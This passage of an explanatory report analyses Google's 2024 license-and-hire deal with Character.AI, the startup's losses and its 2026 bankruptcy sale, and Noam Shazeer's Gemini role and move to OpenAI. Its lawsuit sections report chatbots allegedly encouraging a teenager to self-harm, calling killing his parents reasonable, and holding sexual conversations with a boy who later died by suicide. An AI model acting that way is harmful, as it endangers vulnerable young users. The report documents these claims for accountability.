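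The hardest practical problem is deciding which hires a rule should cover. CCIA objects that a company can't know in advance whether the people it hires are the "core" of a startup, or whether the startup will survive without them. A vague rule could require notification for ordinary hiring. Limiting the rule to deals in which the buyer also pays out the startup's investors would avoid most of this difficulty and would still have covered Google's deal.

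### What Google gave up

Google got a non-exclusive license from Character.AI. Buying the company would have given it the chatbot, the brand, the relationship with millions of users and every model the company built afterward. According to Alphabet's accounts, the license was only a small part of the price, and much of the remaining value depended on people who could resign.

Buying Character.AI would not in itself have stopped Shazeer from resigning. It would have left Google with more after he did, though perhaps not much more. In October 2026 Disney agreed to pay just $20 million for assets of the bankrupt startup, though they would presumably have been worth more if its founders had stayed. Google still has only the right to use language models from 2024 under the license, if that right hasn't expired.

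## What happened to Character.AI after its founders left?

Character.AI ran for 26 months without its founders. Its revenue grew, but it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In December it agreed to sell itself in two parts for about $52 million, roughly 2% of its valuation in the Google deal. Earlier that year, it and Google had settled lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children.

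### Two chief executives and the end of its own models

Dominic Perella, the general counsel who became interim chief executive, had spent many years as an executive at Snap, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. A few days after the deal, he spoke to about 100 employees at a staff retreat in Napa, California. He expected them to yell at him, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). They knew him only as the company's lawyer and questioned him hard about its future.

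After the deal, Character.AI stopped developing its own large models and relied on open ones, which anyone can download and run. This saved the cost of training, but the company still had to pay for the computation behind every reply. Shazeer had spent years finding ways to make that computation cheaper, so his team's departure probably also made this cost harder to reduce.

Karandeep Anand, a former Meta executive, replaced Perella in June 2025. That summer the company was already considering a sale or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, but neither rescued it. Campbell (2026) reported in *Disney hires ex-CEO of AI company it accused of copyright infringement* that Disney hired Anand in September 2026, a year after accusing Character.AI of copying its characters. Character.AI had lost two chief executives to much larger companies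 in about two years. Colin Adams, who works for a financial advisory firm, took over and led the company into bankruptcy.

### Users, revenue and losses

The best figures come from a sworn declaration that Adams gave the bankruptcy court. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) describes the declaration in detail. The table compares these figures with earlier ones from the declaration and from press reports.

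| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (February 2025) | About 12 million (October 2026) |
| Monthly subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August 2026) |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
| Employees | About 140 (August 2024) | About 86 (October 2026) |

The company was therefore making more money from fewer people. Its total revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026 was about twice its monthly revenue in mid-2025. The user figures may not be fully comparable, since Adams didn't explain how the company counted users. Those who remained spent an average of two hours a day on it.

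Heavy use was also expensive. Adding the August revenue to the monthly loss gives costs of roughly $14 million a month. Computing made up 45% of costs, according to Rijo, which would be a little over $6 million a month. Even without staff costs, the company would have lost money that month.

Its savings couldn't cover such losses for long. TBPN Digest's *Character AI's dark side* (2025) put the company's cash at $100 million in January 2025, though this is fairly weak evidence because the source is a summary of commentary. That amount would have covered losses of just under $5 million a month until the bankruptcy.

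### What the families alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, two months after the deal. She alleged that the app lacked proper safeguards and had an addictive design. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) said companies had made their chatbots seem human, flatter users and remember personal details in order to hook children.

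Other families then sued, including two in Texas in December 2024. One of the Texas families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and had described killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The claims in these cases included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

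The families sued Shazeer and De Freitas because the two men had designed the service and run the company. Their case against Google relied on the claim that the founders had developed the underlying technology there, while working on LaMDA, and had left because Google wouldn't release it. This caution, which many people later called a business mistake, helped the families argue that Google had known about the risks.

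### The 2025 ruling in Florida

In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Garcia's case, refused to dismiss most of it. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' replies. Conway wasn't prepared to decide at that stage that the replies were speech. She let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively designed product, and dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

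She also kept Google in the case on two grounds. Google could be liable as the maker of a component if it had helped build its technology into the app. It could also be liable for aiding Character.AI if it had known the product was dangerous and had still given substantial help. The founders also remained defendants.

The ruling meant that Google faced a trial, and the internal documents and testimony that come with one. It didn't establish that Google had done either of these things, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and decides only whether it would support a legal claim.

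In January 2026, before any trial took place, Google and Character.AI told the courts that they had agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings. The companies didn't disclose the terms, so it is unclear how much of the money came from Google. Character.AI was losing millions of dollars a month, which gave the families' lawyers good reason to want a richer defendant.

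### Limits on minors and new lawsuits from states

Character.AI had been adding restrictions since the first lawsuits. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters for sexual and violent content, and began notifying users after an hour of continuous use. In October 2025 it announced that minors would lose access to open-ended chats, and it introduced a system for checking ages. Lawyers for the families told Fortune they worried about how the company would carry out these changes and how suddenly losing a chatbot would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on it.

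The ban may have driven away some users, but it probably doesn't explain most of the fall from 20 million monthly users to 12 million. State attorneys general later said that minors held 2.1 million of the company's more than 21 million American accounts, or about 10%. Minors could have been a larger share of active users, though, because some used the app more than adults did and others presumably lied about their age.

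The settlement didn't end the company's legal trouble. Kentucky sued the company, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google, on January 8, 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) alleged that the app encouraged suicide, self-injury and isolation and exposed minors to sexual content. Pennsylvania sued in May over characters that claimed to be licensed medical professionals.

### Bankruptcy and the sale to Disney

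On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reported that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, and the figures for August support that.

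Two buyers won the auction in December. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology, along with some of its legal claims. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered over $32 million for the app, brand and AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that about $24.7 million of that was cash. The bankruptcy court planned to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

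In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) contrasts Disney's $20 million with Google's $2.7 billion and calls license-and-hire deals a disaster. The comparison is a little unfair because most of Google's money went to the shareholders so that the founders and their team could leave, and neither buyer in 2026 could get those people.

It is also hard to blame the bankruptcy mainly on Google. Character.AI was struggling before the deal, and two of the deaths that led to lawsuits had already happened. Google's money then let it operate for two years without outside investors. But the deal also took away the people most likely to make its popular, expensive service cheaper to run. Character.AI might have raised more money with its founders, although lawsuits and regulators would have put off investors either way.

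### How far the license protected Google

The license left Character.AI responsible for its own debts and lawsuits, which gave Google some protection. The deal alone does not make Google liable to the startup's creditors, and Kentucky's decision not to sue Google suggests that keeping the startup separate helped somewhat. If Google had bought the company, it would have owned the main defendant in all of these cases.

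But a license doesn't protect a company from claims about its own conduct, and the families accused Google of helping to create the product. Setzer died about five months before the deal. Google could have faced much the same accusation even without paying Character.AI, so the form of the deal was largely irrelevant to those lawsuits.

Disney sought stronger protection than Google had. It waited to take its license until Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and the company asked the court to approve the transaction "free and clear" of other people's claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Google's private contract could not bind the families in this way.

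### How employees and users fared

Investors and founders did best from the 2024 deal because they received cash before the company's value collapsed. Those who invested in March 2023 got back about 2.5 times their money. Shazeer's reported proceeds were many times what the company sold for in 2026. He and De Freitas still had to defend themselves in Kentucky, however.

The employees who stayed got cash for their old shares at the same price, but their new stake in the company is probably worthless. Creditors are paid before owners in a bankruptcy, and the two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before legal fees.

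Disney agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 Character.AI employees at a total of about $60 million a year, or up to $1 million each on average, and the vast majority of those with offers accepted, according to Sizov (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report. As many as 26 of the roughly 86 employees may have received no offer. The three-year total is $180 million, according to *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026). Disney also set aside $30 million in retention pay, some of it due one and two years after the sale closes, according to Yang (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Yang also reports that Character.AI described morale as extremely low and its staff as close to leaving en masse.

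The remaining staff depended on a second deal, which Google's deal did not guarantee them. In that second deal, much as in the first, a large company hired the chief executive, took a non-exclusive license and recruited most of the technical team.

Users had much less say. They began seeing advertisements in mid-2025, and Koebler writes that the company made the product worse in an attempt to cut costs. Their private conversations then went up for sale in the bankruptcy. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that an early draft of the sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for user data. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge made Character.AI reveal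 that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind Smirks and Pangs.

Under the terms the company announced in December, adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories after the sale, which would exclude minors' accounts. The sale is better for users than a shutdown, which was likely without a buyer, but the new owner will inherit a service with no record of covering its costs.

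## What did Google get from Shazeer's return?

Google got 22 months of work from Shazeer as a technical co-lead of Gemini. Gemini improved greatly in that time and briefly led all its competitors in late 2025, but it had fallen behind in coding by the time he left. If the whole $2.7 billion was for him, he cost Google about $3.9 million a day. That is roughly 3% of what Google planned in 2024 to spend on AI, so a fairly small improvement in efficiency could have covered the cost. Nobody outside Google can tell whether he produced one, because more than 3,000 people worked on Gemini.

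### What he worked on

Shazeer was a vice president of engineering and led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, described how they divided the work in a May 2026 conversation with all three. He said that Dean focused on hardware and Shazeer on models. Vinyals also worked on models but was moving into agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as fixing a bug in a large program. Kavukcuoglu himself looked after Gemini's overall direction and how well it fit Google's products. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes some lines in this conversation to the wrong speaker, but this passage names the other three, so it is almost certainly his.

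In his February 2025 interview with Patel, Shazeer described how the team improved Gemini. Researchers first test an idea on a small model, ideally within a day. They try the promising ideas on larger models and then combine the best ones. He said improvements that worked separately failed to work together about half the time. Somebody then has to decide what to keep, and every researcher wants their own invention in the final model. As a technical lead, Shazeer presumably made many of these decisions, though he didn't say which ones.

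He also expected large gains from having a trained model do more computation before it answers, which engineers call inference-time compute. He thought Google could afford to make its models more expensive to run if this made them smarter, because text from a language model was about 100 times cheaper than text in a paperback. A dollar bought about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model, but only about 10,000 tokens' worth of paperback.

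The Decoder reports that Google brought Shazeer back specifically to improve its reasoning models. Google released its first experimental reasoning model in December 2024, four months after he returned, and later built reasoning into all Gemini 2.5 models. The timing is consistent with him contributing, but four months is a short time to develop a new kind of model, and there is no public evidence that he led the project.

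### What the press credited him with

Reuters wrote in June 2026 that Shazeer had been credited as a "key figure" in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT, but it did not name anyone who credited him. Two Chinese reports differ on his role in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Long (2026), writing for the financial site Wallstreetcn, says he led this work for the new generation of Gemini, while the technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026) says only that he took part. The weaker claim is safer because neither report cites a document or a colleague.

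Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, by Comanici, Bieber and colleagues (2025), lists Shazeer as a contributor but doesn't give anyone's role, so it doesn't settle what Google got from his return. Ars Technica counted 3,295 names on the list, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. Their order doesn't show how much he contributed either. Google describes it as random, although the initials of the first 43 people spell out "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash".

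The technical report shows how much Google relied on Shazeer's earlier research. Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, so it combines the designs from his two best-known 2017 papers. But those papers are public, so Google didn't have to rehire him to use them. Gemini 1.5, released before he returned, already had the same basic design.

### Gemini's record while he was there

By mid-2024 AI companies were racing to turn language models into products, and Google wasn't winning, according to Fast Company. Google's models then improved quickly. The table compares Gemini 1.5 Pro, from before Shazeer's return, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using scores Comanici and colleagues published in mid-2025.

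| Coding test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (writing Python programs) | 30.5% | 74.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 16.9% | 82.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 34.2% | 67.2% |

Ordinary users also preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, it scored 122 points higher, which means people would choose it about two times out of three. The Gemini app had 400 million users by then.

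These figures compare Google only with its own past, and its competitors were also improving. The best evidence that Google caught up came in late 2025, when Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency, because Gemini's test results and user growth threatened ChatGPT, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (2026). Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's model had been the smartest in the world "for a brief moment".

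Google did not keep its lead. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and planned to release its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June. Over those four months, Anthropic released two significant updates to its Claude Opus models and introduced Mythos, a new class of model that was especially good at coding and long tasks. In the week after Shazeer's announcement, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Chinese companies such as Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

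eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) found no visible stall in Gemini's usage or its adoption by businesses. This is weak evidence of Gemini's quality, since Google can offer it to billions of people who already use its other products.

Google DeepMind engineers blamed the slide largely on coding. One told Nolan that from the summer of 2025 Google concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents. Gemini's coding did improve, as the table shows, but it started from a low level and the other companies improved too. By May 2026 Google had changed its priorities. Vinyals said in the conversation with Shazeer that the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash was mainly about coding.

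Shazeer was a co-lead during both the recovery and the slide that followed, so if he deserves some credit for Gemini 3, he probably deserves some blame for the slide too. His share of the blame depends on who decided to prioritize chat over coding in 2025, which Google hasn't disclosed. Kavukcuoglu's description suggests that he, more than Shazeer, was responsible for setting such priorities.

### The cost per day

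Character.AI announced the deal on August 2, 2024, and Shazeer announced his departure 684 days later, on June 17, 2026. The $2.7 billion works out to about $3.9 million a day over that period. Reuters couldn't establish when he would leave, but an extra month would only reduce the figure to about $3.8 million a day.

This calculation assumes that Google paid only for Shazeer. Google also got the license, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers, so the table shows several other calculations.

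| What counts as the cost of Shazeer | Amount | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of the cash | $2.7 billion | $3.9 million |
| The cash plus Google's canceled claim on Character.AI | About $3.1 billion | $4.5 million |
| The cash minus $413 million for the license and other identifiable assets | About $2.3 billion | $3.3 million |
| Half of that $2.3 billion, with the rest for his colleagues | About $1.1 billion | $1.7 million |
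| One of 32 equal shares of that $2.3 billion | About $71 million | $0.1 million |

The third row somewhat understates Google's cost because it subtracts the $413 million from the cash. Subtracting it from the full price of $3.1 billion would bring the cost back to $3.9 million a day.

The equal split in the last row is surely too low, because Google mainly wanted Shazeer. Attributing the full payment to him gives a figure that is too high, because a research team that already works well together also has value. A fair figure is probably between $1.7 million and $3.3 million a day, though the 50% share behind the lower number is only an illustration. His salary and any Alphabet shares he received would add to the cost of all these estimates.

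A daily rate also leaves out what Google kept after Shazeer left. Google still has whatever he added to Gemini and the work of any Character.AI researchers who stayed, though it hasn't published how many did.

### The value of keeping him from rivals

Google may also have paid to stop someone else from hiring Shazeer. Character.AI had reportedly held informal talks with Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies both build competing models. If keeping him away from them was worth $1 million a day to Google, the net cost of his work falls from $3.9 million to $2.9 million a day.

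Nobody has published a serious estimate of this benefit, and Alphabet's share price is only a weak guide to it. The shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer's announcement, according to Kahn. A 5% fall erases $50 billion for every trillion dollars of market value, about 18 times the price of the deal. But John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, had just announced he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Investors were reacting to both departures, and perhaps more to what they implied about Google than to the loss of the two researchers.

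The benefit may also have been small. Without the deal, Shazeer might have stayed at Character.AI, which was no threat to Gemini. And Google only delayed his move to a rival, since he later left for OpenAI, the competitor Google was trying hardest to catch when it rehired him.

### Whether the deal paid for itself

Google could certainly afford it. Alphabet's profit in the third quarter of 2024 came to about $3.9 million every 20 minutes.

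The $2.7 billion payment is better compared with Google's spending on AI. In 2024, Google planned to spend $12 billion a quarter, or about $90 billion over 684 days. The payment is 3% of that. The true share was probably lower, because Google went on to build more data centers.

So if Shazeer's work let Google do the same amount of AI computing with 3% less hardware, the saving would have been about as large as the price of the deal. That is a modest saving to expect from someone who has spent much of his career making models cheaper to train and run. But it would count only if Google's other researchers wouldn't have found it without him, and many of them work on the same problem. Some of the $90 billion would also have paid for things that better model design can't make cheaper, such as land and buildings.

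Higher revenue could also have covered the cost. If Gemini 3 kept even a small share of Google's search users from switching to ChatGPT, it was probably worth far more than $2.7 billion. But Shazeer was one of Gemini's many developers, so he can't be credited with all of that value.

### Why nobody can measure his share

Gemini improved for many reasons. Dean told Patel that each new generation owes at least as much to better algorithms, model designs and training data as to more hardware. Comanici and colleagues describe changes in all of these areas for Gemini 2.5. Google trained it on a newer type of chip, filtered the data more carefully and used more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good answers. New software also let training continue within tens of seconds of a hardware failure, instead of stopping for ten minutes or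 more, as it had before. Shazeer may have contributed to some of this, but much of it was not model design.

Other leaders also made large contributions. Google makes its smaller Flash models partly through distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. Vinyals and Dean developed this method with Geoffrey Hinton years earlier. Vinyals said new Flash models kept matching or beating the previous generation's larger Pro models. The Gemini project began in early 2023, about a year and a half before Shazeer came back.

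Even a complete list of Shazeer's ideas wouldn't clearly show what percentage of Gemini's gains to credit to him. If two researchers each invent an improvement that does nothing without the other's, removing either one loses the entire gain, so each researcher could fairly claim all of it. This is a realistic problem for Gemini because its improvements often affect one another.

The usual way to measure a change's effect is to run an experiment with and without it. Google can do this with small models, but Shazeer told Patel that at the largest scale researchers run each experiment only once. Google never trained a second Gemini 3 without his changes, and doing so would have been extremely expensive.

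The small experiments would still be the best evidence, because they could show how much computation each of Shazeer's proposals saved and which ones Google used in a released model. A statement of who did what, like the footnote in the transformer paper, would also help. So would planning documents from the summer of 2025 that show who decided to put coding second. Google has little reason to publish any of this, since competitors would also learn how Gemini works.

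Gemini's progress since June 2026 is only limited evidence of how much Shazeer contributed. Other senior researchers left at around the same time, so a decline could be due to their absence rather than his. Gemini 4, which Google released in September 2026, may well include work he did before he left, so an improvement wouldn't show that he had been unimportant.

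## Why did Shazeer leave for OpenAI, and what followed at Google?

Shazeer gave no reason when he announced on June 17, 2026 that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He was probably frustrated with Google's slowness and Gemini's position, and attracted by shares in OpenAI before its planned stock market offering. But most of the evidence is about Google DeepMind's researchers in general, and very little is about him. His departure didn't cancel the 2024 deal, and there is no sign that Google got any money back. Seven weeks after his announcement, Google said that the two other Gemini co-leads were also leaving and that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as Google DeepMind's chief executive.

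### The announcement and his new job

Shazeer announced the move on X on Wednesday, June 17, California time. Some reports give the date as June 18 because it was already the next day in universal time. OpenAI told its staff on June 17, according to Long. In the post, which Moyo (2026) reprints in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer called the decision "difficult" and said he was proud of the team at Google and what they had built together.

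*Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) reports that Google said it was grateful for Shazeer's "meaningful contributions". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Shazeer's post that he had wanted to work with him since OpenAI began: "Only took 10 years. I think it will be worth the wait." Neither the post nor the reply mentioned Daniel De Freitas or the other Character.AI researchers who had moved to Google in 2024, so neither suggests that the team was following Shazeer to OpenAI.

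Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, welcomed Shazeer as head of architecture research, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). A model's architecture is the design of its neural network, meaning its parts, how they connect and what each one computes. Long, drawing on a report by The Information, writes that Shazeer will look for new architectures and keep developing the transformer. Software company Pokee AI's blog post *Transformer Co-Inventor Shazeer Joins OpenAI, Erasing Google's $2.7B Bet* quotes Chen praising Shazeer's work on transformers, mixture-of-experts models and efficient decoding.

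Shazeer is best known for his work on model architecture. A better architecture can improve every model a company trains afterward, but researchers first have to test it at small scale and then train a large model with it, so it could take OpenAI a year or more to see the full benefit of hiring him.

He may be useful sooner in other ways. Axios points out that the most sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience with enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. At Google, Shazeer saw which ideas worked on small models but failed on large ones. Companies rarely publish their failures, so a researcher who remembers them can avoid repeating expensive experiments, even without taking documents or code.

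### Shares in OpenAI before a stock market offering

When Shazeer announced his move, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. An employee who joins a company before it goes public can make a great deal of money. The company usually bases the number of shares it awards on its latest private valuation. If the stock market then values the company at twice as much, a $100 million award becomes worth $200 million, and the employee can eventually sell it. Alphabet's shares can rise too, but they are less likely to double quickly because Alphabet is already one of the world's most valuable companies.

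Google DeepMind employees thought this was one reason for the departures. Three current employees and one former employee spoke to Nolan about the lab's problems, and one said there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". They also blamed aggressive recruiting by rivals and frustration at being behind. Their comments were about the departures as a group, so they are only indirect evidence of why Shazeer left.

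Kahn considers money the simplest explanation but an unlikely one, because Shazeer was already so rich that another fortune would change his life much less than the first one did.

OpenAI could still have offered Shazeer enough money to influence his decision. The Information has reported that OpenAI reserved $50 billion for stock awards to help it compete for AI researchers. One percent of that would be $500 million, at least half of what he reportedly made from the Character.AI deal. Nobody has reported what OpenAI offered him.

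Google's attempt to keep Shazeer may also have made it cheaper for him to leave in June 2026. Kahn thinks he was probably among the researchers who received special Google stock options that vest faster than usual, which Google introduced to compete with very large offers from companies such as Meta. Faster vesting makes an award more attractive, but it also leaves the researcher with less unvested pay to lose after a year or two.

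### The possible end of a retention period

Another common explanation is that Shazeer had waited until he no longer had to stay. The evidence is one sentence in Kahn's article, which says that any required earn-out period had "presumably" ended. An earn-out is the part of a purchase price that the buyer pays later if the seller meets certain conditions. Kahn doesn't report that Shazeer had one. Alphabet's accounts suggest that most, and perhaps all, of the $2.7 billion didn't depend on anyone staying.

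The dates don't show whether Shazeer stayed through a two-year retention period, if he had one. He announced his departure about six weeks before the second anniversary of the deal, which seems slightly too early. But Dey and Cai couldn't establish when he would leave, so he could have announced the move in June and stayed on the payroll until August.

Even if a retention period had just ended, that would explain only the timing of Shazeer's departure, not his reason for leaving.

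### Google's slowness

Shazeer had already left Google once, in 2021, because it wouldn't release his chatbot. According to Kahn, people believe Shazeer wrote an anonymous memo before he left. The memo, which later leaked, described Google as too bureaucratic, slow and cautious to beat smaller rivals in AI. Current and former Google DeepMind employees told Kahn in June 2026 that these criticisms were still valid.

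Huxiu blames Google's bureaucracy for Shazeer's latest departure too. It writes that after he returned, conversational AI products still needed reviews by several departments, so each new version took months, far longer than was normal in the industry. At OpenAI, it says, a team can release a product quickly once the technology works. This explanation is plausible, but the article is commentary on his motives, which he has not confirmed.

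By 2026, Google no longer refused to release chatbots, as it had in 2021, and it had put Gemini into products with billions of users. A complaint about slowness would therefore have been about how long reviews took and how much risk Google would accept. Kahn suggests that Google moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared, then returned to its old habits once its search business seemed safe. Google can do well with a competitive model that is slightly behind the best, because it can put that model in front of an enormous number of people. That strategy may suit shareholders, but it gives an ambitious researcher little reason to stay.

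Alphabet's defenders countered that a company with billions of users and large profits can't take the same risks as a startup that loses money. This is a fair defense of the reviews, because a mistake by Google would reach far more people. The reviews are still frustrating for the people who have to wait for them.

### Gemini's lag and influence over research

By June 2026 Gemini had fallen behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, especially in coding, which could have pushed Shazeer to leave. Axios says top researchers consider a company's chance of leading the field, along with money, computing power and trust in its leaders. Many people in the industry also expect AI systems to start improving themselves soon. A researcher who believes this would care a lot about where they work in the next year or two, since later contributions might matter less.

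He also left in the month Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google missed that target and then another in mid-July. As a technical co-lead, Shazeer must have had a good idea of how the model was doing, and he might have stayed for the release if he had expected it to do very well. But he may have already finished his part of the work.

Shazeer was partly responsible for Gemini, which makes its lag a less convincing explanation for his departure. The explanation would be stronger if he had argued for different priorities and lost. Nolan's sources say Google neglected coding in 2025, but they don't say what Shazeer thought about it.

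He may also have wanted more influence over research. At Google he led Gemini jointly with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and at OpenAI he runs architecture research. The new job sounds narrower, but he may have more freedom in it. Someone who mainly wants to design neural networks could reasonably prefer full control of that work to a third of the responsibility for a project with thousands of contributors.

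Access to computing power is a weaker explanation, because Google designs its own AI chips and has one of the largest supplies of computing in the world. Shazeer could have wanted a larger share of it for his own experiments, but no one has reported this.

### Politics and internal disputes

Some Google DeepMind researchers left over the company's military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June and said the agreement had prompted his decision, according to Nolan. Military work is a poor explanation for Shazeer's move because OpenAI had signed a similar agreement. It could more easily explain moves to Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on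 autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The Information reported in 2025 that Google had deleted some of Shazeer's posts on its internal forums after disputes with colleagues over transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other topics. Huxiu lists these disputes among his reasons for leaving, though he didn't mention them when he announced the move.

### Which explanations fit best

Google's slowness is the reason for leaving that has the most support from Shazeer's own history, since he had already quit over it once. But he knew the company well when he returned in 2024, so something must have changed by June 2026. The two clearest changes, which both help explain the timing of his departure, were that Gemini had gained and then lost the lead, and that OpenAI was approaching a stock market offering.

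The other two co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, left in August to start a company rather than join one that was about to sell shares. Dean told The New York Times that outside a public company, the founders could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Since all three co-leads left within two months and only one went to OpenAI, conditions at Google were probably part of the reason. Money could still have been a motive, because founders can also become very rich.

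OpenAI's interest in Shazeer probably mattered too. Altman had wanted to hire him for a decade, and a personal approach from the head of a leading AI company can persuade someone who isn't looking for a job. These explanations are compatible, since a researcher can be frustrated with an employer for a year and leave only when a good offer arrives.

### What "unwinding" the deal would mean

Shazeer's resignation did not return Google's money or give back what Google had bought, so it did not unwind the deal in the legal sense, which means putting both sides back roughly where they were before it. Pokee AI's headline nonetheless describes his move as "erasing" Google's bet.

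| | If someone legally reversed the 2024 deal | What happened when Shazeer left |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Google would get its $2.7 billion back | No reported repayment |
| Technology | Google would lose its license | No reported change to the license |
| Ownership | Former shareholders would take back their stakes in Character.AI | No change |
| People | Google might have to release the researchers it hired | One researcher moved to OpenAI |

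Google would have had trouble recovering the money. Character.AI had passed about $2.5 billion of it to shareholders, who had sold their stakes and didn't have to repay it if Shazeer left. The startup spent much of the rest and filed for bankruptcy four months after he left. Shazeer could owe Google money only if his contract required him to repay some of it. Neither Dey and Cai nor Kahn mentions a repayment, and Google hasn't published his contract.

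The license was an agreement between Google and Character.AI, separate from Shazeer's employment, so it would normally continue after he resigned. Neither Quartz (2026) nor eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) reports that it ended. It could have ended if the contract had a fixed term or depended on his staying, but neither Google nor Character.AI has disclosed such a condition.

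Character.AI's bankruptcy threatened Google's license more than Shazeer's resignation did. US bankruptcy law generally lets a company keep using licensed technology even if the bankrupt owner tries to cancel the contract. Google may therefore keep its rights after the startup sells its models, though a license for models from 2024 is probably worth very little now.

So Google lost the person it had mainly paid for, but his departure took away nothing else that it got from the deal.

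### China's order to reverse Meta's purchase of Manus

At about the same time, in June 2026, The Information reported that China's government was forcing Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore.

Meta bought Manus itself, so reversing the purchase requires Meta to hand over its ownership and somebody to pay for it or return the original price. According to The Information, Manus's original investors were moving to reverse the deal while the startup's revenue was soaring. That growth gave them a good reason to want their shares back. Character.AI's former investors would have had no such reason, since they would have been exchanging a large profit for shares in a company losing millions of dollars a month.

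The two cases also differ in that a government forced Meta to give up a company, probably against its wishes, while Shazeer chose to leave Google for another job. The Justice Department had opened an inquiry into Google's deal, and regulators could in principle still challenge it, but Shazeer didn't need their permission to leave.

Even a legal order can't fully undo a deal. China can make Meta give up its shares in Manus and perhaps stop using its software, but Meta's engineers will still know what they learned about how Manus builds its agents. Reversing a license-and-hire deal would be harder still, because the buyer mostly gets the knowledge of people who can choose where to work. A court might cancel Google's license, but it could hardly order Shazeer to go back and run Character.AI.

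### John Jumper's departure and Alphabet's share price

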